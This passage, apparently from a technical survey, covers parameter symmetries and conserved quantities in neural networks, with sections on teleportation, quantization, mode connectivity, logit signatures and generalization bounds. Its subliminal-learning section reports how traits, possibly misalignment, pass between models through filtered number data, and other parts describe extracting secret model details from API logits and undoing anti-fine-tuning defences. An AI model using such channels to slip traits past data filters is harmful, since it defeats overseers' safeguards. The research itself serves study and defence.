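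Later work has extended the formulas, mostly for linear networks. In a diagonal network, each input has its own chain of single weights, and conserved quantities express every weight in a chain in terms of the last one. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) uses this to analyse training in the limit where the initial weights go to zero. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) solves the learning dynamics of linear networks whose conserved matrix is a multiple of the identity.

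Marcotte and colleagues study two-layer linear networks whose hidden layer is no wider than the larger of the input and output. They prove that if the conserved matrix is not a multiple of the identity, the starting weights and the current function do not always determine how the function will respond to the next gradient. The response can also depend on the route training took. The question is open for wider hidden layers. In ReLU networks, by contrast, the products of weights along each path, together with the balances, determine all the weights from almost every start. This gives a self-contained equation for how those products change during training, but does not by itself give a formula for where training ends.

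Real training may also erase the initial values. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) varied the initial weight scale of ResNet-9, a small image network, from 0.1 to 2.5 times a reference value. The network uses batch normalization, which divides each channel's signal by its standard deviation, so multiplying a channel's incoming weights by a positive number has almost no effect on the output. Gradient flow then keeps the squared size of those weights nearly fixed, so the experiment in effect varied conserved quantities.

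Networks at every scale of initial weights reached more than 99.5 per cent accuracy on the training images when trained by plain gradient descent with batches of 128 images and a learning rate that started at 0.001. Test accuracy ranged from 85.0 per cent for the smallest initial weights to 58.6 per cent for the largest. Training for 5,000 passes instead of 300 barely changed the gap. So a quantity that training conserves, or nearly conserves, can greatly affect a network's answers to new inputs.

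Other training methods removed most or all of the effect:

| Training method (batches of 128) | Range of test accuracy across initial scales |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent, learning rate 0.001 | 26.5 points |
| Gradient descent, learning rate 0.1 | 8.1 points |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 4.3 points |
| Gradient descent, learning rate 0.01, strong penalty on large weights | 0.3 points |
| Standard recipe with momentum, weight decay and altered copies of images | 0.0 points |

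The standard recipe also gave the best accuracy, 94.2 per cent. Das and colleagues conclude that the same techniques improve generalization and remove the effect of a network's initial scale. Weight decay also erases balances, and *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses this to extend a theorem about balanced deep linear networks to unbalanced ones. Das and colleagues tested only small image networks, but large language models are also trained with Adam-type methods and weight decay, so their initial balances are probably a poor predictor of what they learned.

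### Symmetry as an organizing principle

In *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems*, Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025) make the much broader claim that parameter symmetry is the main cause of sudden jumps in learning, the match between a network's complexity and its task, and the increasingly abstract features in deeper layers.

The argument starts from symmetric states, which are weight settings that a symmetry leaves unchanged. For the symmetry that swaps two neurons, these are the settings where both neurons have the same weights. Such neurons receive identical gradients, so gradient descent keeps them identical whatever the data. This restricts the functions the network can learn. For example, the network a₁ max(0, b₁x) + a₂ max(0, b₂x) computes |x| when a₁ = a₂ = 1, b₁ = 1 and b₂ = −1. If both neurons start with the same weights,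 the output stays zero on one side of x = 0, so the network cannot learn |x|.

This does not conflict with the proof that smooth conserved quantities are silent, because the difference between the two neurons' weights is not conserved in general. It stays fixed only when it is exactly zero, which random initial weights avoid with probability 1. Ziyin and colleagues argue that weight decay and the noise from random batches nevertheless drive networks towards symmetric states. Learning would then consist of leaving some symmetric states and returning to others, changing the network's effective number of parameters each time.

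In a small network that started near a symmetric state, the loss fell rapidly during the periods when neurons separated. This is only a correlation, and neurons have to separate for the network to learn anything complicated. Two image transformers with 80 million and 300 million weights showed similar degrees of symmetry in their attention layers. This fits the idea that the task limits complexity, but two models are a small sample.

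Classifiers often show neural collapse, in which the internal representations of all images of one class become nearly identical. In a more convincing experiment, Ziyin and colleagues removed the symmetries of the image network ResNet-18, and images of the same class kept clearly different representations. They also prove that deep linear networks trained with gradient descent on random batches can develop matching representations in all their layers, up to a rotation and a scale factor, even if they differ in depth, width and initial weights. Many other weight settings compute the same function without this match, so here symmetry and training noise select the representation rather than the function.

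Ziyin and colleagues acknowledge that in most of their examples symmetry has its effect only in combination with weight decay or noise, that some of the phenomena may have other causes, and that a deeper principle may lie behind symmetry. The evidence supports an influence of parameter symmetry on how networks learn, but it does not establish symmetry as the main cause in large models. The theory also does not predict which outputs a particular model will give.

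### Quantities that only one dataset conserves

So far, a conserved quantity had to stay fixed on every possible dataset. If it only has to stay fixed on a particular dataset, the model's outputs can themselves be conserved. For example, if the linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is trained only on inputs along (1, 0), the second input is always zero, so the gradient with respect to w₂ is also zero and w₂ never changes. The model's prediction for (0, 1) is w₂, so if w₂ starts at 0.7, the prediction stays at 0.7 whatever the model learns about the first input.

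This law is exact and concerns an untested input. It holds for finite steps as well as for gradient flow, although weight decay would shrink the prediction. The law is informative because nothing in the data bears on the second input. The conserved output comes from the initial weights, which are usually random.

Very wide networks in the kernel regime have a more general version. The relevant quantity is the tangent kernel,

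K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′),

which measures how strongly a training step on x′ changes the output for x. With half the squared error summed over the examples, gradient flow gives

df(x)/dt = −Σ_i K(x, x_i)(f(x_i) − y_i).

If the kernel stays constant and K(x, x_i) is zero for every training input, the output for x never moves. For other inputs, a combination of outputs stays fixed. Let k(x) be the list of the values K(x, x_i), let K be the table of kernel values between the training inputs, which must be invertible, and let f(X) be the list of outputs on them. Then

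f(x) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹f(X)

does not change during training, because both terms change at the same rate. Once the network fits the data, f(X) equals the desired outputs, and the formula gives the prediction for every untested input. In the worked example with a large balance, the kernel is proportional to the inner product of the inputs. It is 10 between (0, 10) and (2, 1), and 5 between (2, 1) and itself, up to the same factor. The initial function is zero, so the prediction is (10/5) × 2 = 4, as in the table.

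Woodworth and colleagues saw the frozen predictions when they trained a model on 60 entries of a simple 10 × 10 matrix and had it predict the other 40. In the kernel regime, those 40 predictions stayed at their initial values. Closer to the rich limit, training moved them to approximately the right values. The quantity that made untested outputs predictable was therefore no longer conserved once the model began to generalize usefully.

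Symmetric data can create conserved quantities as well. People often add transformed copies of each example to a dataset, such as mirrored images. Gallev, Shahverdi and Flinth (2026), in *Conservation Laws from Data Symmetry in Neural Networks*, asked when this produces conservation laws that arbitrary data would not. Their simplest case is a linear model with three inputs and squared error, where every example (x₁, x₂, x₃) comes with its two cyclic shifts and all three copies have the same desired output. Gradient flow then conserves

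(w₁ − w₂)/(w₁ + w₂ − 2w₃).

This is the ratio of two outputs, f(1, −1, 0) and f(1, 1, −2). If the weights start at (3, 1, −1), the outputs are 2 and 6, and their ratio stays at one third while both shrink. The law can involve outputs because it holds only for symmetric datasets. But it gives little information about the end of training, when both outputs typically approach zero.

The new law depends on using the squared error as the loss. Averaged over the three shifts, this loss treats all directions perpendicular to (1, 1, 1) alike, so the data's three-member symmetry gives the loss a continuous rotation symmetry. Gallev and colleagues prove that this generally does not happen with non-polynomial margin losses, such as the logistic loss, which depend on the product of output and label. The power series of such a loss has infinitely many terms, which together make it possible to recover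 the gradient of each shifted copy from the averages. Symmetric data then supply all the gradient directions that arbitrary data would, so no new law appears.

The theorem covers finite symmetry groups and smooth networks, except at exceptional weights, such as those of a network that already respects the symmetry. It does not directly cover the usual language-model loss, which compares the scores of many tokens and is not a function of a single product.

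Gallev and colleagues also found a new conservation law for a simplified attention head without softmax, trained with squared error. If the dataset contains every rotation of the token vectors, the subspace spanned by the columns of the query, key and value matrices stays fixed during training. They tested this with 4,096 random rotations and their negatives instead of every rotation. The subspace drifted slightly, but several orders of magnitude less than in training without the rotated copies.

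## Networks with equal outputs that respond differently to change

Two networks that compute the same function are sure to give the same answers only until their weights change. People often fine-tune a finished model on new examples, round its weights to save memory, or average it with another model. The result depends on the original weights as well as the function they compute, so a behaviourally silent quantity can still affect what the model does after such a change.

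### One more training step

In the model f(x) = abx, the weights (a, b) = (2, 2) and (4, 1) both compute 4x. Suppose training continues on a new example, x = 1 with desired output 5, using half the squared error as the loss. Since ab − 5 = −1 for both pairs of weights, the gradient is (−b, −a), and one step with learning rate η = 0.1 adds 0.1b to a and 0.1a to b.

| Weights before | Function before | Weights after one step | Function after |
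|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4x | (2.2, 2.2) | 4.84x |
| (4, 1) | 4x | (4.1, 1.4) | 5.74x |
| (400, 0.01) | 4x | (400.001, 40.01) | about 16,004x |

The new slope is ab + η(a² + b²) + η²ab, and a² + b² varies along the orbit even though ab does not.

With small enough steps, all three networks would still end at 5x, but for (400, 0.01) that requires a step size below about 0.0000125.

### Choosing weights for how they respond

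Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry Teleportation for Accelerated Optimization*, use this effect to speed up training. Their method occasionally moves the weights to a point with the same loss but a larger gradient, and then continues as usual. *Improving Learning to Optimize Using Parameter Symmetries* (2025) explains the benefit with a standard bound,

L(θ_{t+1}) ≤ L(θ_t) − (η/2)‖∇L(θ_t)‖²,

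which guarantees a larger drop in the loss when the gradient is larger. The bound requires a step size of at most 1/C, where C limits the curvature of the loss. In the two-weight model the gradient has no maximum along the orbit, and the curvature grows with it, so moving too far leads to the third row of the table.

Teleportation made gradient descent converge faster on test functions, small regression problems and handwritten digits. *Continual Optimization with Symmetry Teleportation for Multi-Task Learning* (2025) notes that the 2022 algorithm was for small networks, such as those with three layers. The survey by Zhao and colleagues also describes the opposite approach of designing training methods that treat all points of an orbit alike. Path-SGD, for example, gives larger weights proportionally larger updates, so rescaling a ReLU network does not affect what it learns.

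Equivalent networks also respond differently to rounding. Rounding (2, 2) to whole numbers changes nothing, but (10, 0.4), which also computes 4x, becomes (10, 0) and computes zero. Large language models have a similar problem when engineers store them in 4 bits per number. Numbers stored together share one scale, and a single very large number makes that scale too coarse for the rest.

Suppose a format can store only whole multiples of a step, from −7 to 7, and the values are 14 and 0.9. The step must be 2 to reach 14, so 0.9 becomes 0. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives about 10.54 and 9.26. The step is now about 1.51, and after rounding and rotating back, the values are 13.84 and 1.06. The small value is not lost because the rotation spreads the large one over both coordinates.

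*QuaRot* (Ashkboos et al., 2024) applies such rotations to the vectors that pass between a transformer's layers, and adjusts the neighbouring weights so that the outputs stay the same before rounding. Liu and colleagues (2024) found that, after rounding, some random rotations score up to 13 percentage points higher than others on reasoning tasks, so their method, *SpinQuant*, trains the rotation. *GaugeQuant* extends this work to other symmetries.

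Rosati and colleagues proposed in 2025 to reparameterize open models, whose weights anyone can download, to make them harder to fine-tune. For example, fine-tuning the weights (400, 0.01) with an ordinary step size fails. But anyone who recognizes the rescaling can change the weights back to (2, 2) without data or training, and any defence that relies on a known symmetry has the same weakness.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

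In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a language model can acquire another model's traits from seemingly unrelated data. They told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. After removing every reply that contained anything other than numbers, they trained a fresh copy of the same model, the "student", on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. Misaligned behaviour could spread in the same way, so filtering the training data for harmful content may not be enough.

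Their theorem explains the effect for a teacher and student that start from the same weights θ₀. The teacher takes one small gradient step on its own loss L_T, which moves its weights by Δ = −η_T∇L_T(θ₀). Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs that the student will imitate. On the unrelated data, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student minimizes half the squared difference, its first step is ηJᵀJΔ, which changes the teacher's loss, evaluated at the student's weights, by about

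∇L_T · ηJᵀJΔ = −(η/η_T)‖JΔ‖².

This can't be positive, so for small steps, imitating the teacher on any data moves the student towards the teacher's goal or at worst leaves it where it was. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem guarantees this only for the student's first update.

A network with three weights shows the mechanism. It computes a "trait" output abx and an unrelated output cbx from one input x, so both outputs depend on b. The teacher starts at a = b = c = 1 and takes one gradient step with learning rate η = 0.1 towards a trait slope of 2. This raises a and b to 1.1, so the trait slope becomes 1.21 and the unrelated slope 1.1. Three students, all starting with both slopes equal to 1, then learn to match only the teacher's unrelated output. Under gradient flow, c² − b² stays constant during this training.

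| Student's initial (a, b, c) | Trait slope before | Trait slope after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1.049 |
| (10, 0.1, 10) | 1 | 1.100 |
| (0.1, 10, 0.1) | 1 | 1.00001 |

The students compute the same function at the start and train on the same data, but they acquire very different amounts of the trait. A student with a large b and a small c fits the data almost entirely by changing c, which the trait does not depend on. Here the balance, a behaviourally silent quantity, determines how much of the trait each student acquires.

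The same thing happens in networks that recognize handwritten digits. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) trained teachers with ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs that training ignored. They then trained students with the teachers' initial weights to match only the three extra outputs, on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, the students averaged 55 per cent accuracy on real digits, with a range of 26 to 76 per cent. Guessing would give 10 per cent.

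Kitkana and Arora also measured the angle between the gradient for imitation and the gradient for recognizing digits. The two were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but they pointed slightly the same way in 78 per cent of the steps. When they removed the shared component from each step, the students' accuracy on digits fell to 10 per cent, although the students matched the extra outputs as well as before. The slight alignment was therefore the cause of the students' ability to recognize digits, which fills part of the gap left by the one-step theorem.

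Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* that the number of extra outputs in this experiment limits how many of the teacher's features the student can pick up, and that random noise works better than real images because it activates more of the shared hidden features. They call shared initial weights a strict prerequisite in this setting.

### Do teacher and student need the same weights?

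For language models, researchers disagree about when the effect occurs. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect mainly to a single direction in the model's activations. Telling the teacher to love an animal shifts its activations in this direction, and fine-tuning the student on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activations similarly. Removing the direction from the teacher while it generated the numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect. A direction taken from one model did not reliably help predict another model's numbers, which could explain why transfer between different models is weak.

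Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses few computing resources. It keeps the original weight matrices fixed and trains a small addition to each. In one series, a student named the wolf in 50 per cent of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 13 per cent without a system prompt. The starting rate was 9 per cent. The effect vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights. Blank and colleagues found that it also did not appear when they trained with plain gradient descent instead of Adam.

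Neither restriction held in later experiments. *Subliminal Steering* (2026), which adds a chosen direction to the teacher's activations, achieved transfer with full fine-tuning and, after a search for good settings, with plain gradient descent. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) combined full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent and still saw transfer in a model with 160 million weights.

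Tang and colleagues also ran the most direct test of whether the starting weights matter, using versions of this model that differed in their initial weights, the order of their training data, or both. They counted a run as a success if the student's preference for the teacher's animal was stronger than that of every control student.

| What the two models shared | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs |
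|---|---|---|
| Everything (same trained model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Every row is far above chance, so the effect does not require shared weights, though they make it much stronger in this family. The pattern is less clear elsewhere. Among OLMo models with a billion weights, pairs with different initial weights and the same training text did slightly better than pairs with the same initial weights and different text. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of its sampled numbers, identical models had no consistent advantage.

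None of this contradicts the theorem, which gives conditions that guarantee transfer will begin but does not rule out transfer without them. Traits can also pass between models in ways that do not depend on matching weights. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that had the same frequencies, 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer remained in the 160-million-weight models. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that positive sentiment about a person or place can pass between model families through ordinary-looking text. Choosing a teacher from another family therefore probably reduces the risk but does not remove it.

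Models trained with the same recipe can respond differently to the same data, even without a teacher. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on lists of uniformly random numbers and changed which animal a model called its favourite by leaving selected numbers out of the loss. The most effective numbers to leave out differed between models that shared a recipe but had different random seeds or data orders.

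### Straight lines between networks

If models with similar weights respond alike to training, they may also behave alike on untested inputs, but plain distance between weights is a poor measure of that similarity. The weights (2, 2) and (400, 0.01) compute the same function even though they are almost 400 apart. The weights (400, 0.01) and (400, 0.02) are only 0.01 apart, but their functions have slopes of 4 and 8.

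Researchers therefore often look at the loss along the straight line between two networks' parameters, (1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B, with t between 0 and 1. The barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on this line exceeds the average of the two networks' losses, weighted by the same 1 − t and t. If the barrier is close to zero, the networks are linearly mode connected.

Symmetries can create a barrier between networks that compute the same function. The earlier network 3 max(0, x) + 5 max(0, −2x) returns 3 for the input 1 and 10 for −1, and swapping its two neurons doesn't change these outputs. But averaging the original weights with the swapped ones gives two neurons with incoming weight −½ and outgoing weight 4, and the resulting network returns 0 for the input 1 and 4 for −1. Undoing the swap before averaging removes the barrier.

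In *Git Re-Basin* (2022), Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa reordered the neurons of one large network to match another, and connected independently trained image networks without a loss barrier, provided the networks were wide enough. Reordering was not enough for transformers, so Theus and colleagues also used rotations and other invertible changes in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025). They found paths with low or zero barriers between independently trained vision transformers and between GPT-2 models.

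Low barriers make it possible to merge models by averaging their weights. This works most easily for models fine-tuned from the same starting point, which usually need no reordering. A merged model's low loss on the data used to test it is little evidence of how it behaves on other inputs. In the earlier linear model with a single training example, the weights (0.8, 0.4) and (1, 0) both fit, as does every point on the line between them, so there is no barrier. On the input (0, 10), however, the first pair of weights gives an output of 4 and the second gives 0.

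Some real models show a link between connectivity and behaviour. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned many copies of one pretrained language model on the same text-classification tasks. The copies formed clusters, with low barriers within each cluster and high barriers between clusters. On test sentences designed to tell strategies apart, one cluster largely ignored word order, while another relied on syntax. Lubana and colleagues (2023) followed this up for image classifiers in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*. They argued that two models that remain disconnected after accounting for symmetries rely on different features of the input.

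This evidence supports using a barrier as a warning sign, but the linear model shows that a connection doesn't prove similar behaviour. Juneja and colleagues also needed the special test sentences to find out what each cluster did.

### Equal test scores, different answers

Ordinary tests can miss such differences. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT to decide whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the final classifier. All scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the standard test. But their accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second.

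D'Amour and colleagues (2020) found the same problem in medical imaging and other applications. They called it underspecification because the training task does not determine which of many equally good models results.

It already occurs in networks with two hidden neurons. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained such networks on XOR, a task with four inputs where the answer is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. They found six solutions in two families that compute different functions. A simple illustration is the pair

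|x − y| and max(0, x + y) − 2 max(0, x + y − 1).

Both are correct on all four inputs, but for x = 3 and y = 0 they return 3 and −1. In cases like these, the functions differ, so the disagreement does not come from parameter symmetries. More tests could reveal it if they included the right inputs.

### Equal functions, different internal representations

When outputs can't distinguish two models, researchers often compare their hidden activations. Parameter symmetries make this unreliable too. Suppose a network computes max(0, x₁) with one hidden neuron. Its activation is 1 for both (1, 0) and (1, 5), so the network represents the two inputs identically. Adding a second neuron, max(0, 100x₂), with an outgoing weight of zero leaves the function unchanged, but the activations become (1, 0) and (1, 500). The new neuron also changes how the network learns. If the output for (1, 5) is wrong, the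 gradient with respect to the zero weight is 500 times the error, so the next training step will make that weight nonzero and the neuron will start to affect the output.

Theiss and colleagues worked out how much the representation in a network with one hidden layer can change while the function stays the same. They describe a representation by the inner products between the activations for every pair of inputs, a common measure in neuroscience and machine learning. Parameter symmetries can change it only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features. In a wide enough ReLU network, these changes can make the representation match almost any reference pattern, or almost its exact opposite, without changing the function. For ten inputs in general position (which requires at least nine input dimensions), 44 more neurons than the function needs are enough. Networks with different functions can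 also have nearly the same representation.

This freedom largely disappears if the network has the smallest weights that can compute its function. Theiss and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, all such minimal networks represent inputs the same way, whatever their width. Features that do not contribute to the function vanish, and the others count in proportion to their contribution. Weight decay pushes networks toward smaller weights, so representations in real models may be more informative than in the worst case. But the theorem applies only to exact minima in networks with one hidden layer.

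## Output regularities that leave conduct open

Some regularities of neural networks concern outputs, and a few hold exactly even on untested inputs, but they leave most of a model's behaviour undecided. Some hold for all, or almost all, models of a given design, whether those models behave well or badly. Others describe a model's average error on data like its training data, and that error can be low even if the model fails badly on rare inputs.

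### Scores in a small space

A language model's last step computes the scores Wh, where h is a hidden vector of d numbers and W is an output matrix with one row per token. Every score vector is therefore a linear combination of the d columns of W, regardless of how the earlier layers produce h. With d = 4,096 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the scores satisfy at least 45,904 independent linear equations on every input.

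Take three tokens and a single hidden number h, with weights 1, 2 and −3. The scores are h, 2h and −3h, and softmax turns differences between scores into logarithms of probability ratios, so

ln(p₁/p₃) = 4 ln(p₂/p₁)

for every input. If h = 1, the probabilities are about 26.8, 72.7 and 0.5 per cent. If h = −1, they are about 1.8, 0.7 and 97.6 per cent. Both sets satisfy the equation, but the earlier layers decide which inputs lead to which set, and the equation does not restrict them.

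Different models have different output matrices and so different spaces. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) used this to study models whose weights are secret. Some providers reveal probabilities only for the top few tokens but let users raise the scores of chosen tokens. By raising a few tokens at a time and correcting for the increase, a user can recover the whole distribution, which takes about 25,000 requests for a vocabulary of 100,000. Once d independent distributions are known, they span the space, and each new one takes only about 800 requests. Finlayson et al. estimated from nearly 6,000 distributions that OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo had a hidden size of 4,096.

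The space also serves as a signature. An output from one training checkpoint of a model with 70 million weights fitted that checkpoint's space, but not those of the checkpoints just before and after it. An auditor could use this to detect unannounced updates. If the scores change but the space does not, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. A new hidden prompt can make a polite assistant rude without changing the signature.

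Most language models also normalize the hidden vector just before the last step, which fixes its length apart from a small correction. Vectors of equal length lie on a sphere, and the output matrix stretches the sphere into a high-dimensional ellipse. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) showed in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* that the probabilities from a single generation step identify the model. They reversed the stretching and checked whether the resulting vector had the right length. In tests on open models, the true source was always the closest match by several orders of magnitude.

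Anyone can forge the linear signature by combining d collected outputs, but known ways of forging the ellipse require fitting it first. For d = 4,096 the ellipse has about 8.4 million unknowns, and the fitting time grows as d⁶. Finlayson and colleagues therefore propose using the ellipse like a secret key that authenticates messages. This would establish which model produced an output but not whether the output is true, because a model's true and false answers all lie on its ellipse.

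In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) found, more broadly, that tables of scores for many prompts and many responses also have approximately low rank. They could generate a response to one prompt by combining the model's outputs on unrelated or even nonsensical prompts. This comes closer to predicting behaviour, but low rank only implies that suitable coefficients exist for each prompt, and someone still has to find them.

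### Tokens that can never rank first

In the three-token example, token 1 can never be the most probable, because token 2 scores highest when h is positive and token 3 scores highest when h is negative. The same happens in larger models whose output layer adds no constants, whenever a token's row in W is a weighted average of other rows. The token's score is then the same weighted average of those other tokens' scores, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. A decoder that always picks the top token would never produce this token.

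A token that a model can never rank first, whatever the input, would restrict its behaviour, but such tokens are rare. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) found none in 7 older language models, such as BERT and GPT-2. It found some in 13 of 143 translation models, but these were mostly single characters and garbled fragments, and only two were recognizable word stems.

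Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that even two hidden dimensions are enough to give any chosen token a probability as close to 1 as desired. For example, suppose the tokens' rows are evenly spaced around a circle. A hidden vector that points towards one row gives that token the highest score, and multiplying all the scores by a large enough number brings its probability close to 1. With 50,000 tokens, the second-highest score is only about 8 parts in a billion lower, so the multiplier has to be enormous. With thousands of dimensions, the rows can be much farther apart.

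The restriction on whole distributions also seems mild. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) compared language models with next-token frequencies in real text. On the sample studied, an unconstrained approximation of the same rank fitted those frequencies much better than even the largest models did.

The narrow output layer may matter more during training, because the error signal passes back through it. Godey and Artzi found that the signal loses 95 to 99 per cent of its size there. They also trained a model with d = 576 on an artificial language in which every text repeats a single token. Some weight settings solve this task almost perfectly for any vocabulary size, but with 131,072 tokens training failed at every learning rate they tried. Here too, the design affects which function training reaches, even though the model can represent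 the right one.

### Different prompts, different internal states

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a transformer almost surely maps any two different prompts to different hidden vectors at the last token. This means the map from prompts to these vectors is almost surely injective, so a transformer loses no information when it condenses a long prompt into one vector.

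The proof treats the squared distance between the vectors for two fixed prompts as a function of the weights. If the activation functions are real-analytic (GELU is, ReLU is not), this function is too, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Some choice of weights always gives the two prompts different vectors, so the function is not zero everywhere. Random initial weights therefore give the two prompts different vectors with probability 1.

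Training preserves this result because a gradient step cannot compress a region of positive volume into a set of zero volume. The theorem covers any finite number of steps with step sizes between 0 and 1, including steps on random batches. Since a limited context allows only finitely many prompts, the result holds for all of them at once. It can fail if someone deliberately gives two tokens identical embeddings (input vectors).

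Nikolaou and colleagues made billions of comparisons in six language models and found no two prompts with the same hidden vector. Coarse rounding can break this result: *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found no collisions in full precision or with 8-bit activations, but a modest number with 4-bit activations. Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered exact prompts from the hidden vectors at every position by trying candidates for each token in turn, so a leak of these vectors can expose the user's text.

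Injectivity excludes very few functions. The model f(x) = abx sends different inputs to different outputs whenever its slope ab is nonzero, so injectivity rules out only the zero function. Similarly, any property that holds for all but a negligible set of weights can exclude only functions that no weights outside that set compute. Two language models can both carry a warning from the prompt in their hidden vectors, even if one follows the warning and the other ignores it.

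### Limits on what transformers can compute

Other theorems limit the tasks that a transformer can perform in one pass, which computes the scores for the next token. They use a class of problems called TC⁰, which *Let Me Think!* (2025) defines as the problems solvable by circuits with a bounded number of layers and a size at most polynomial in the input length. Each gate in these circuits can check whether enough of its inputs are on.

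A transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC⁰. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that extra width does not remove this limit, even if it grows polynomially with the input. If the precision stays constant as inputs grow, the transformer can solve only problems in the smaller class AC⁰, whose circuits cannot count arbitrarily high.

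The standard example of a task beyond these limits is deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ circuits cannot do this for inputs of every size, but nobody has proved it. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) describes strong lower bounds for TC⁰ as a central open problem. The November 2026 proof that VP ≠ VNP concerns circuits that add and multiply, and Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that it does not imply the corresponding result for ordinary logical circuits.

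Even if the conjecture is true, a real model could still be deep enough to solve the path problem for large inputs. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) constructs transformers that solve it for inputs of size n with 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, which is 38 layers for n = 1,024 and 58 for about a million. Models can also write out intermediate steps and read them back, which *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) lists among the known ways to increase what transformers can compute.

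These limits also do not determine how a model uses an ability it has. Adding one gate that reverses a circuit's answer keeps the circuit in TC⁰, so if one model of this kind can approve exactly the safe requests, another can approve exactly the dangerous ones. A proof that a model cannot perform some harmful task would, however, restrict its behaviour.

### Sharpness and rescaling

Researchers try to distinguish between models of the same design by looking for properties of their trained weights that predict error on new data. One old candidate is sharpness, the curvature of the loss around the trained weights. Flatter solutions are expected to generalize better because small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss.

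For the loss ½(ab − 4)², the sharpness of a minimum, measured by its largest curvature, is a² + b². This is 8 at (2, 2), 17 at (4, 1) and about 160,000 at (400, 0.01), but all three settings compute the same function, abx = 4x, and so have the same error on any test. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues generalized this in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017), showing that rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the function. High sharpness therefore cannot by itself imply poor generalization.

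Low sharpness is more informative. Since a² + b² is at least 2|ab|, a curvature of 8 means the slope is at most 4 in absolute value. Taking the lowest curvature on the whole orbit, which is 2|ab|, removes the arbitrary part, so the result depends only on the function.

### Measures that survive rescaling

The path norm applies a similar idea to larger networks. It multiplies the absolute values of the weights along each path from input to output and adds up the products. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, it is

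B = Σ_i |a_i| · ‖b_i‖₁,

where ‖b_i‖₁ is the sum of the absolute incoming weights. The earlier network 3 max(0, x) + 5 max(0, −2x) has a path norm of 3 × 1 + 5 × 2 = 13. Rescaling a neuron leaves each product unchanged.

Suppose that all m inputs lie between −1 and 1, and that the loss lies between 0 and 1 and changes no faster than the output. For n independent training examples, a standard argument then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network with a path norm of at most B satisfies

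average loss on new data ≤ training loss + 4B√(2 ln(2m)/n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

With B = 13, one input and a million examples, the middle term is about 0.06. For deep networks the number of paths is huge and the bound usually becomes useless. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues calculated a path norm of about 10³⁰ for a standard image network in *A Path-Norm Toolkit for Modern Networks* (2023). (The path norm also gives a crude Lipschitz bound.)

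PAC-Bayes bounds concern a network with random noise in its weights. Let P be a distribution over weights chosen before seeing the data, and Q the distribution after training. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n)),

where R̂ is the average error on the n training examples, R the average error on new data from the same source, and KL a measure of how far Q has moved from P. For n = 60,000, δ = 0.05 and a training error of 2 per cent, a KL of 5,000 gives a bound of about 22 per cent, and a KL of 500 gives about 9 per cent.

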